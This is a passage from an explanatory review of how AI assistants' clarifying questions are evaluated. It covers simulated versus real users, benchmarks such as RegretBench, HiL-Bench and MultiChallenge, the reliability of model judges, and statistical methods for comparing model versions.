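| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulator matched speakers of African American English and Indian participants least well. Each row has only about 40 people, so the smaller differences could be chance, and the differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The evidence for a gap between the American dialect groups is stronger. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American English speakers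 were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

Giving the simulator an identity didn't reliably bring its results closer to those of real users. When the researchers told it that it had a typical Indian name and lived in Mumbai, its results moved 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants. A similar Kenyan identity moved its results 8.6 points further from those of Kenyan participants.

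Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24% of those with people. In 62% of the failures with people, they blamed the user alone, typically for misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. A developer who studies only simulated failures will see few of the misunderstandings that a good question from the assistant could have prevented.

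### Do simulators make hard tasks look harder?

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation understates how well an agent does on the hardest tasks. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that simulators make agents look better than they are. Most of the conflict probably comes from how Seshadri's team defined "hardest".

They ran each task five times with a simulated user and sorted the tasks by how many runs succeeded. The hardest group contains the tasks that failed all five times, so its simulated success rate is 0% by definition. The success rate with real people could not be lower, and with American participants it was 30.8%. Some of these tasks may have failed every simulated run by bad luck. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ = 0.17). A fresh set of simulated runs would probably have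 scored above zero too.

The reverse happens at the other end, where simulated success is 100% by definition and people can only do worse. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by their average result across all the simulators, instead of their result with the one being scored.

Over all 18 tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of the simulated conversations and 45.2% of those with Americans, a gap in the same direction as in the other study. The 50.0% is a result of the design, because the researchers chose three tasks at each level of simulated success from 0% to 100%. New simulated runs would probably score somewhat higher, since the agent averaged 67.8% on the full set of retail tasks, and this would widen the gap. Simulation may still understate success on some hard tasks, but this experiment can't show by how much.

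### Realistic users as training partners

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training an assistant with a more realistic simulated user keeps it from learning habits that suit only simulated users. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, in the same way but with different simulated users. One was a larger Qwen model told to play a user, and another was that same larger model after further training on the users' messages in WildChat.

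Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the realistic user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained model and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player.

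A developer who tested only with the role-player would have missed this. Model judges raised the first assistant's score with the role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 over the course of training, but the trained assistant scored only 72.9 with the realistic user. The other assistant scored 82.5 with the realistic user it had trained with, and 88.7 with the role-player, which it had not trained with.

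Improving the role-player helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of real requests, the assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained model 55.4% of the time. Starting from real opening messages and adding personas raised this to 61.3%, and the realistic user raised it to 68.4%. WildBench also comes from WildChat, which may favour an assistant trained with an imitation of WildChat's users, so the human study is better evidence. But the human study doesn't show that the assistant became better at clarifying, because participants chose the reply they preferred and nobody checked whether the assistant had asked about the right things.

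Naous and colleagues found a smaller benefit from realism. Before each message, their simulated user writes a private note with a thought about the last reply, a rating from 1 to 5 and a record of whether the assistant followed instructions. They included the note because they think people who dislike an answer often just rephrase their request. In the WildChat data, a language model classified about 14% of user messages as criticizing the previous reply and 1% as praising it, so it is seldom possible to tell from the words alone what the user thought.

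On 909 conversations that people had rated, the private ratings from the smallest of these simulators correlated with the human ratings at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size simply told to play a user. For the largest size, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, a difference that was not statistically significant. The private ratings are therefore informative but far from a substitute for asking people.

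When the researchers trained an assistant with these simulators, the share of WildBench requirements it met rose from 28.8% to 39.8% with the role-player and to 41.1% with the realistic user, as scored by the same judge. The 1.3-point difference is hardly more than the variation between repeated tests. No people used the trained assistants, so Suh and colleagues' experiment remains the main reason to think that realism in training matters to users.

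Realism is also hard to combine with staying on task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) counts a simulated conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the intent, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the instruction, and passes as human-written on at least one of three detectors of artificial text. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on task but passed a detector only 10.2% of the time. The best earlier simulator trained on real messages produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the paper's own simulator, UserLM-2.0.

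### Checks to make before trusting a score

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) shows that a simulated user that sounds human may not produce the right scores. Kantharuban and Mueller used human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study to compare several ways of giving a simulator a persona. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the user, one method made the messages much harder for a judge to tell from real ones. But the agent's success rate with that simulator differed by 22 points from its rate with people, compared with 9 points for the simulator with no persona.

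*AutoSim* (2026), which tests search systems that hold a conversation, gives a more favourable example. A prompted simulator found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users had found nothing. Training the simulator on feedback from real users' behaviour removed this bias and also made it indistinguishable from them. Realism can help, then, but researchers have to check its effect on the results directly. Before relying on a simulator to test clarification, they should make at least these checks:

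1. Read a sample of conversations and count the errors that could have changed the result. *EVA-Bench* screens out calls that the simulated user has spoiled, most often by hanging up in the same turn as it gives the agent an essential detail. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) labels each conversation valid, invalid or uncertain, and reports this separately from the assistant's score.
2. Compare how much the simulated user and real people reveal before the assistant asks. In the 50-task experiment with GPT-5-mini, the simulator put 43% of its words into its first two messages, and people put in 32%.
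3. Check that the agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks with people as with the simulator, using new runs instead of the ones that sorted the tasks by difficulty.
4. Repeat the test with a different simulator, and with people from each group that the assistant is meant to serve.
5. Have people try several assistants on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and see whether they put them in the same order.

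The last check matters most for anyone choosing between assistants. A simulated user who volunteers everything greatly helps an assistant that never asks questions but does little for one that would have asked anyway, so the error could easily reverse their order. If the simulator instead added ten points to every assistant's score, the order would stay the same.

Few studies have checked whether simulators rank agents correctly. The human experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues each used a single agent, so they can't show this. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) asked 45 people to rank three assistants in a cooking game, and its scores agreed with their preferences in 78.5% of pairwise comparisons. Its simulated users matched people well in some respects, such as how they felt about interruptions, but talked to the assistant much more often than real people did.

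## Scoring a whole clarifying conversation

Even with a perfectly realistic simulated user, researchers have to decide what counts as a good conversation. Before moving the right meeting, one assistant might ask which meeting with Sam the user means, another might ask four questions, and a third might just guess correctly. A test that checks only the final calendar would give all three full marks.

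### Why the obvious scores mislead

One simple score is the share of requests that the assistant meets with a question. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, went further and marked whether ten models asked or answered at the right moment. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, each with a clarifying question, and had a simulated user reply in six different ways. If the user replies precisely or refuses to say more, the model should normally answer. If the reply is vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong, it should normally ask again. These are some of the results, as the percentage of correct choices:

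| Model | After a precise reply | After a vague reply | After a refusal | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 72.9 | 57.9 |
| o3 | 55.9 | 73.3 | 56.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 14.5 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 35.6 | 74.8 |

Qwen tends to answer whatever the user says, so it scores very well with precise users and poorly with vague ones. Gemini asked again in about 85% of the cases where the user had just refused to say more. The average score doesn't show either habit, and it is also biased towards asking. An assistant that always asked another question would be right for four of the six kinds of reply and average about 67%, ahead of o3.

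Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask for clarification too rarely. Qwen's 21% accuracy on the third turn fits that conclusion, but after a refusal, seven of the ten models asked again more often than they answered. The conversations are also written in advance, so a model's question never gets a reply, and the ask-or-answer score can't measure whether the question would have helped.

A judge can also rate how well the assistant handled the conversation. In *ToolTurns*, a language model rated nine agents on qualities such as relevance, efficiency and how well they adapted to the user, and separately decided whether each request had succeeded. GPT-5.4-mini got the highest rating, 0.817 out of 1, but had the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order. On one problem, GPT-5.4-mini was rated 0.925 despite failing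 all three of the user's requests. It made few calls to outside software and wrote coherent answers, which raises the rating whether or not the user gets what they asked for.

Final success is the hardest of these scores to dispute, but an assistant can succeed without understanding the user. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated travellers who only hint at what they want. A traveller who prefers direct flights might mention a packed schedule. For each part of the trip, the best option earns 1, other suitable options earn 0.8, and everything else earns 0.

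When GPT-4o could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, it scored 0.33 and uncovered 27% of the traveller's preferences. When it could recommend several and get credit for the best, it scored 0.71 but uncovered only 15%, because a longer list is more likely to include something suitable even when the assistant knows less about the traveller. Counting the preferences uncovered wouldn't be enough to measure performance either, since with one option allowed, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most, 34%, but recommended slightly worse options than GPT-4o.

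### How RegretBench scores a conversation

Ta and colleagues built RegretBench to score the result together with the effort of reaching it. It contains 6,664 ambiguous requests, of which 377 are product searches and the rest factual questions. They kept only requests whose wording gives an assistant a reason to ask a clarifying question. For example, they kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because forts often share a name, but excluded "What is Neymar known for?" because almost everyone who asks it means the same person.

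Each request comes with a list of possible intents and the points on which they differ, such as the country. A conversation about Fort Amsterdam might go like this:

1. The software picks one intent at random, giving each the same chance. Suppose it picks the fort in Ghana instead of the one in Curaçao.
2. The assistant sees only the user's question. It asks, in its own words, "Which country do you mean?"
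3. The software matches this to the closest point on the list, which is the country. If a question matches nothing on the list, the software marks it as unsupported and the conversation gets no closer to the hidden intent.
4. The simulated user, GPT-5 Nano in these experiments, replies "Ghana", and the software updates its record of which intents are still possible.
5. The assistant asks something else, up to a limit of five questions, or answers. The software then checks which intent the answer fits.

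The score for the conversation is:

- **Reward** = success − interaction cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the final answer fits the hidden intent and 0 if it doesn't. The interaction cost is the number of tokens the assistant wrote, multiplied by a fixed weight. The penalties are for asking unsupported questions, asking questions after the intent is clear, and failing to answer before the limit. An assistant also loses points when the user's reply is uncertain, contradictory or off topic.

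Some requests are harder than others, so Ta and colleagues compare each assistant with a reference planner. The planner is a program that works directly with the list of intents and the points that separate them. For each request:

- **Regret** = (average reward of the reference planner) − (average reward of the assistant)
- **Normalised regret** = regret / (average reward of the reference planner − average reward of the best immediate answer)

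The denominator of the second formula is the most that clarifying can add on that request, with a tiny minimum to keep it above zero. A normalised regret of 0 means the assistant did as well as the planner. A value of 1 means it did no better than if it had answered immediately, and a value above 1 means it did worse.

### When an extra five points of success isn't worth it

Suppose assistant A succeeds 80% of the time and asks one question, while assistant B succeeds 85% of the time and asks four. Each question costs 0.05, the reference planner earns 0.90, and the best immediate answer earns 0.40. With no other penalties, the scores are:

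| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 |
| Regret | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 |
| Normalised regret | 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 |

B is right more often, but A has the lower regret. This order depends on the cost of a question. If that cost is c, the assistants tie when 0.80 − c = 0.85 − 4c, which gives c = 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. The rewards at several costs are:

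| Cost of each question | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.017 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Changing the penalty per question would also change the planner's reward, but both assistants face the same planner, so this can't affect which one scores higher. B is better only for users who would rather answer a question than lose 1.7 percentage points in the chance of success. As in the Sam example, scoring a wrong answer −1 instead of 0 doubles the largest penalty at which a question is still worth asking, so B would then win at any penalty below about 0.033.

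A regret figure therefore means little unless readers know the penalty applied to each question. If developers also publish the success rate and the number of questions, readers can apply a penalty that suits their own users.

### What the models scored

Ta and colleagues ran the factual questions three times each with cooperative simulated users. These are five of the results:

| Model | Success | Questions asked | Interaction cost | Reward | Normalised regret |
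|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.0 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 4.58 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Comparing GPT-4.1 with Llama 4 Scout shows most clearly why the whole conversation should be scored. They identified the right intent almost equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions, and more of them were unhelpful. After deductions, Scout scored barely higher than it would have by answering every request immediately.

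K2-Think V2's reward of −4.24 comes mostly from the length of its messages rather than from asking too many questions. Counting the final answer, it wrote about five messages per conversation, with an average interaction cost of 0.90 each, compared with about 0.06 for Gemini's messages. If K2-Think V2 had been as brief as Gemini, its reward would have been around zero, which is still bad but much better. Message length also hurt K2-V2, which asked almost no questions but had a higher interaction cost than Gemini.

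A penalty per token measures wordiness more than the effort of answering questions. This penalty explains why Gemini and GPT-4.1 tied on reward even though Gemini was right 4.6 percentage points more often. If the only penalty were a fixed amount per question, Gemini would score higher unless that amount exceeded about 0.25.

Two models also faced users who gave vague or contradictory replies:

| Model | User | Success | Questions asked | Reward | Normalised regret |
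|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 71.1% | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 67.1% | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 67.1% | 2.3 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 77.5% | 1.6 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 77.4% | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 76.9% | 2.5 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The two models earn equal reward with cooperative users, so a developer who tested only with such users would have had no reason to prefer Maverick. Maverick is clearly better with difficult users because it keeps finding the right intent, though it needs about one more question to do so. Qwen's questions did not help it with contradictory users.

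Product searches were harder still. Maverick did best of the three models Ta and colleagues tried, but its normalised regret was 0.99, so the benefit of even its questions barely outweighed the penalty for asking them. Grok 4.1 Fast had been among the better models on factual questions, but here it asked an average of 2.9 questions and had a normalised regret of 2.0.

Adding advice and short examples to the instructions helped only slightly. On the factual questions, it raised Qwen's reward from 0.566 to 0.586.

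### What regret depends on

The reference planner sets a standard that no assistant writing ordinary sentences could meet. Adding a model's regret to its reward gives the planner's reward, which is above 0.99 for almost every model in the results. The planner is therefore nearly always right and loses almost no reward by asking questions. An assistant that found every intent but wrote as much as Gemini would still have a regret of about 0.14. Ta and colleagues say that regret is relative to the benchmark and not a measure of the best possible conversation. That makes it more useful for comparing models than for measuring how close any of them is to ideal.

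They also chose the cost weight and the penalties themselves, and they acknowledge that high-stakes uses may justify extra confirmation.

Ta and colleagues admit that the software may also occasionally mark a useful question as unsupported when matching it to the list. They kept a request about what Bernoulli discovered because it would be reasonable to ask which Bernoulli the user means. Yet they advise models not to ask "Which person do you mean?" when a more specific detail, such as occupation or era, would separate the candidates. People often ask the broader question, and users can answer it easily, but a model could lose points for it while a stiffer question about the person's occupation scores well.

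Zhang and Choi's results on AmbigQA questions suggest that treating every intent as equally likely makes clarifying look more valuable than it would be for real users. RegretBench reduces this problem by leaving out requests with one dominant meaning. That leaves only ambiguous requests, so the benchmark can detect when an assistant keeps asking questions after the intent becomes clear, but not when an assistant questions a request that was clear from the start.

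A few printed figures don't fit the reward formula. GPT-5.4 Nano's penalty is printed as 0.7607, but its other scores imply about 0.076, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. K2-V2's reward is higher than the formula gives for its success and cost, even with no penalty. The rows for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout do fit the formula, so the discrepancies don't affect the main contrasts.

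### What other tests add

A test can discourage needless questions without putting a price on them. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and added three to five gaps to each, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who supplies a missing fact only if the question targets it. They score the questions with:

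- **Precision** = relevant questions / all questions asked
- **Recall** = gaps the agent asked about / all gaps in the task
- **Ask-F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, each covering a different one of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking many irrelevant questions. But the formula gives every gap equal weight, and it balances missed gaps against irrelevant questions in the same way for every task, however serious a mistake would be.

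Reporting precision and recall separately shows a developer what to fix. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps, though 54% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the gaps, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Both models solved more than 85% of the tasks when they had all the information at the start. When they had to ask for it, GPT-5.4 solved 17% and Gemini solved 35%.

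Many of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work, just as the second meeting with Sam appears only in the calendar. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-5.4 has 9.7%. These appear to be the shares of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, rather than Ask-F1 scores, since GPT-5.4's Ask-F1 was above 30% in both kinds of task. The set-up may have changed, because Opus 4.6 now has 38.3%, compared with about 24% in the original results. Even so, agents have clearly become much better at getting missing information when their instructions say that someone is available to help. A ranking by solved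 tasks doesn't show how many needless questions they asked.

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *InfoQuest*, cover more open-ended requests. In one, the user wants to connect with people who understand what they are going through. The user could be an international student or a social media influencer who talks about mental health, and good advice depends on which. After each of the assistant's messages, a judge model checks five yes-or-no items, and the conversation ends when the assistant has satisfied all five or has had ten turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 4.39 items in 8.0 turns.

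One item scores whether the assistant identified campus resources for socializing. An assistant could satisfy it by including student societies in a long list of suggestions, without learning that the user is a student. The test also partly determines the number of turns, because the simulated user reveals at most one piece of information per message, as in Laban and Hayashi's experiment.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is the best known of these tests and has the most recent scores, but it doesn't measure clarifying. It gives a model an already written conversation of up to ten turns and marks only the model's next reply. The 273 conversations test whether models keep to earlier instructions, remember facts about the user, edit the right version of a document and stay consistent with what they said before. In one, the user mentions early on that his girlfriend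 has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes.

These skills matter after a user has answered a clarifying question, because the assistant has to remember the answer and revise its work. The best score was 41.4% in the original experiment and 65.7% in *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026). GPT 6.1 Sol now leads the Scale Labs leaderboard with 82.0%, above the 66% that Gupta and Siegel wondered might be a soft ceiling. The rise from 41.4% isn't all progress, because the update brought in a new judge and revised 54 of the tasks.

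The tests differ as follows:

| Test | What it scores | What it misses | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyMT-Bench | Whether to ask or answer at set points | What the user would have replied | Llama 3.1 70B, 77.1% (2025) |
| InfoQuest | Five checklist items, and turns taken | Whether the assistant learned or guessed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.39 of 5 (2025) |
| UserBench | Suitable travel options, and preferences uncovered | The burden of the questions | GPT-4o, 0.33 with one option allowed (2025) |
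| MultiChallenge | One reply to a finished conversation | Any question the model might ask | GPT 6.1 Sol, 82.0% (2026) |
| HiL-Bench | Tasks solved, and Ask-F1 | Requests with nothing missing | Muse Wonder 1.0, 79.7% (2026) |
| RegretBench | Success minus cost and penalties | Requests with nothing missing | Gemini 3.1 Pro, normalised regret 0.56 (2026) |

### How far to trust a model as judge

Several of these scores depend on a language model's judgement, which is much more reliable for some questions than for others. For each conversation in *MultiChallenge*, a person wrote a specific yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether any of the dessert recipes contains nuts. With these questions, judge models agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time. When they instead had to judge from the whole conversation whether the reply was good, they agreed only 36% of the time. This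 is below the 50% expected from a coin toss, probably because the judges passed many replies that people had failed. No tested model passed more than 41.4% of the conversations, so a judge that passed every reply would have agreed with people at most that often.

Gosai and colleagues also wrote specific criteria for each spoken conversation in Audio MultiChallenge. Their best judge, o4-mini, reached a kappa of 0.87 with human graders, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *ToolTurns*, where the judge had no case-specific criteria, kappa was 0.68 for whether a request had succeeded and 0.53 for the quality of the conversation.

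Judging a clarifying question is closer to the difficult end of this range. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and human raters score models' questions from 0 to 5, and their scores had a correlation of 0.66. GPT-4.1 avoided very high and very low marks. It picked the same best model as the human raters and gave low marks to the models they rated poorly, so it may be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones. It is less suitable for deciding which of two similar questions is better, which a developer improving an assistant needs to know.

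*Ask or Answer* (2026) compared a judge model's ratings of replies about health misinformation with the average ratings of three doctoral students, and found a correlation of 0.57. The two sets of ratings therefore share only about a third of their variation, although the paper calls the judge a reliable stand-in for people. The judge came closer to the students in how it ranked the replies (a rank correlation of 0.72). Agreement was weakest on how well a reply fitted the individual user, which is what a clarifying question should improve.

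Scoring is difficult partly because a judge that sees only the transcript can assess whether a question is polite and relevant, but not whether the answer would change what the assistant does. HiL-Bench gives its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, the list of gaps, so the judge only has to decide whether the question targets one of them. This is much easier, but it relies on the list being complete.

A judge can also go wrong because it sees too little of the conversation. When the *ToolTurns* judge scores a follow-up request, it doesn't see what the agent looked up for earlier ones. If the agent reuses a fact it found two turns ago, the judge may treat it as invented. This could explain some of the drop in success on follow-up requests, but the researchers haven't measured how much.

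## Testing whether a new version clarifies better than the last

Suppose an updated assistant succeeds on 65% of requests that users spread over several turns, up from 60% for the previous version. The gain may come from working out better what users mean, but it could also come from better coding and maths, asking more questions about everything, training on the test items, or chance. The developer needs a test that can distinguish between these explanations.

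### The same tasks in three conditions

The developer should run both versions on the same tasks in the full, concatenated and sharded conditions, so that each request arrives whole, as a list and in pieces. These are four results that a new version might produce, next to the old one:

| Version | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Full minus sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90 | 86 | 60 | 30 |
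| New, stronger all round | 95 | 91 | 65 | 30 |
| New, better in conversation | 90 | 86 | 65 | 25 |
| New, better with reworded requests | 90 | 90 | 64 | 26 |
| New, worse at complete requests | 85 | 81 | 60 | 25 |

The version that is stronger all round helps users, but its score drops as much as before when a request arrives in pieces. The version that handles reworded requests better still scores 26 points lower in the sharded condition than in the concatenated one, the same gap as the old version. The last of these versions narrows the gap only because it does worse on complete requests. If a developer published only the gap, this version would look as good as the one that really improved in conversation.

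The developer should run both versions afresh with the same simulated user, instructions and scoring rule. A published score for the old version isn't good enough, since GPT-4o's loss differed by nine points between two studies of the same 627 requests. Scoring only the final answer is safer, because a version then can't gain by guessing at every turn. The developer should also test the finished product as well as the bare model, because *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that results from the programming interface can be a poor guide to how the chatbot performs.

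### Requests that need a question, and twins that don't

The sharded condition doesn't require an assistant to ask anything, so the test needs a second set of requests in which the user reveals a detail only when the assistant asks for it.

The developer can write these requests in pairs. For example, the user types "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday the 10th, same time" in both cases, but the calendar has two meetings with Sam in the first case and only one in the second. The assistant should ask in the first case and act in the second. It can't do well by asking whenever a request is short or vaguely worded, because the wording is identical.

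*MIRA-Math* (2026) similarly controls what is missing. Its software generates maths problems with one right answer each and withholds specified facts. The model being tested can ask for a fact in its own words, and a second model, which has the facts, must either provide one or decline. The second model can misjudge whether a question matches a fact, but researchers know in advance whether the problem requires a question.

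Each ambiguous request should also appear several times with different hidden intents. In the original Sam example, the most common meaning (the one-to-one, this Thursday) had a probability of 40%. An assistant that always guessed this meaning without asking would score 100% if the test used only that meaning, but 25% if it used all four meanings equally often. Using them equally often is best for exposing guesswork. To estimate how the assistant would do with real users, the developer can weight the results by how common each meaning is, which gives this assistant 40%.

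The test also needs a definition of what counts as a question. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, counts only explicit requests for information, limits or permission that the task needs. It excludes optional follow-ups unrelated to the current task. If those counted, a version that ended every reply with an offer of more help would seem to clarify constantly. The classifier in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* has a separate category for stating an assumption and proceeding, which is worth copying because a stated assumption is sometimes better than a question.

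If an agent asks for clarification during a run, AM-Bench gives that run the result the same model achieved on the complete version of the task. This saves the effort of answering the agent's questions, but it assumes that the agent asked the right question and would have used the answer well. The small models in Su and Healey's experiment often failed at both, so a test of clarifying should continue the conversation to the end.

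The number of questions an assistant asks also affects its score. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers told agents that write database queries how many questions to ask before answering. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. A new version could therefore score much higher just by asking more questions. To rule this out, the developer can give both versions the same limit on questions, or compare their regret, which already includes a penalty for asking.

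### The over-asking check

Suppose the old version asks clarifying questions on 20% of ambiguous requests and 2% of clear ones, and the new version does so on 70% and 40%. A test with only ambiguous requests would show a large improvement but miss the increase in unnecessary questions.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous. The old version asks a question about 40 of the ambiguous requests and 16 of the clear ones, while the new version asks about 140 and 320 respectively. If a question raises the chance of the right result from 40% to 90% for an ambiguous request and doesn't change it for a clear one, the new version gets 50 more right results, but users have to answer 404 more questions. If answering each question is as bad for users as losing 0.05 of a right result, as in the earlier examples of typed chat, the extra questions are equivalent to losing about 20 right results, leaving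 a net gain of about 30. At 0.20 per question, the equivalent loss is about 81, so the update does more harm than good.

The same calculation for other mixes of requests gives these net changes per 1,000 requests:

| Share of requests that are ambiguous | Question costs 0.05 | Question costs 0.10 | Question costs 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +103 | +81 | +37 |
| 20% | +30 | +10 | −31 |
| 10% | +5 | −14 | −53 |
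| 5% | −7 | −26 | −65 |

A test set that is half ambiguous and half clear makes this update look good at all three penalties. Real traffic probably contains fewer requests that need a question; Herlihy and colleagues' rough figure is 23%. An equal split is still sensible for measuring the two question rates, as long as the developer publishes both so that others can apply their own mix and penalty.

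Even where the update pays off, the new version hasn't become better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones. A standard measure from signal detection theory shows this:

- **Discrimination:** d′ = z(question rate on ambiguous requests) − z(question rate on clear requests)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The old version's discrimination is −0.842 − (−2.054) = 1.21, and the new version's is 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78. If the old version had simply become readier to ask, until it questioned 40% of clear requests, it should have questioned about 83% of ambiguous ones. The new version questioned only 70%. The exact figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, but the new version's extra questions about ambiguous requests clearly came with many unnecessary questions about clear ones.

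Real systems show the same problem. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that training methods can lead to similar rates of asking about vague instructions but differ substantially in how often they lead to the right choice across vague and clear instructions together. Zhao and colleagues also found over-asking, but apparently with only eight clear tasks. Their trained model answered five of those directly, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 86%, so a test needs far more than eight clear requests.

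### Whether a five-point gain is real

Suppose the developer runs 300 tasks ten times each, in both conditions and with both versions, and the gap between full and sharded scores shrinks by 5 points on average. The calculation starts with one number per task:

- **Change on a task** = (old full score − old sharded score) − (new full score − new sharded score)

If the old version averages 100 on a task in the full condition and 40 in the sharded one, and the new version averages 100 and 70, the gap on that task has shrunk by 30 points. On other tasks it will have grown. Suppose these 300 changes have a standard deviation of 40 points:

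- **Standard error** = 40 / √300 = 2.31
- **95% interval** = 5 ± 1.96 × 2.31, or about 0.5 to 9.5

The gap has probably shrunk, then, but the true improvement could be nearly 10 points or hardly anything.

The interval would be wider if the developer had ignored that both versions did the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one version's score from the other's on each question. If the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 45 points in each version, treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a standard error of √(45² + 45²) / √300 = 3.67 and an interval from −2.2 to 12.2. But a task that goes badly for one version when given in pieces tends to go badly for the other too. If the correlation between the two gaps is 0.6, pairing cuts the standard deviation of the change to about 40 points without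 requiring more tasks.

Repeated runs remove some of the luck. Part of the variation between tasks is real, because the update helps with some tasks more than others. The rest is chance, and averaging over K runs divides its variance by K. Suppose real differences contribute a variance of 1,200 and the luck of single runs contributes 4,000:

| Runs of each task per version and condition | Standard deviation of the change | 95% interval for a 5-point gain |
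|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | −3.2 to 13.2 |
| 4 | 47 | −0.3 to 10.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| 40 | 36 | 0.9 to 9.1 |

Increasing the number of runs from one to ten helps a lot, but going from ten to 40 adds very little. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons, random variation between runs usually exceeds the variation between questions. On a coding test of 164 problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang studied ordinary benchmarks, not clarifying conversations, but averaging should matter at least as much in the sharded condition because models are so unreliable there.

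The developer should average each task's runs first and then compare tasks, because the task is the unit of analysis. Ten runs of the snowball problem give a lot of information about that problem but none about the other 299. Treating the 3,000 runs per version and condition as 3,000 independent tasks would wrongly shrink the interval to between 2.4 and 7.6.

Related tasks should also be treated as clusters when calculating the standard error. The Sam request with four different hidden intents is one cluster of four items, and a request and its clear twin form a cluster of two. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions on each passage.

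The right interval also depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. If the developer claims only that the gap shrank on these 300 tasks, the real differences between tasks no longer add uncertainty, and the interval is 2.7 to 7.3. A claim about how the assistant handles such requests in general needs the wider interval of 0.5 to 9.5.

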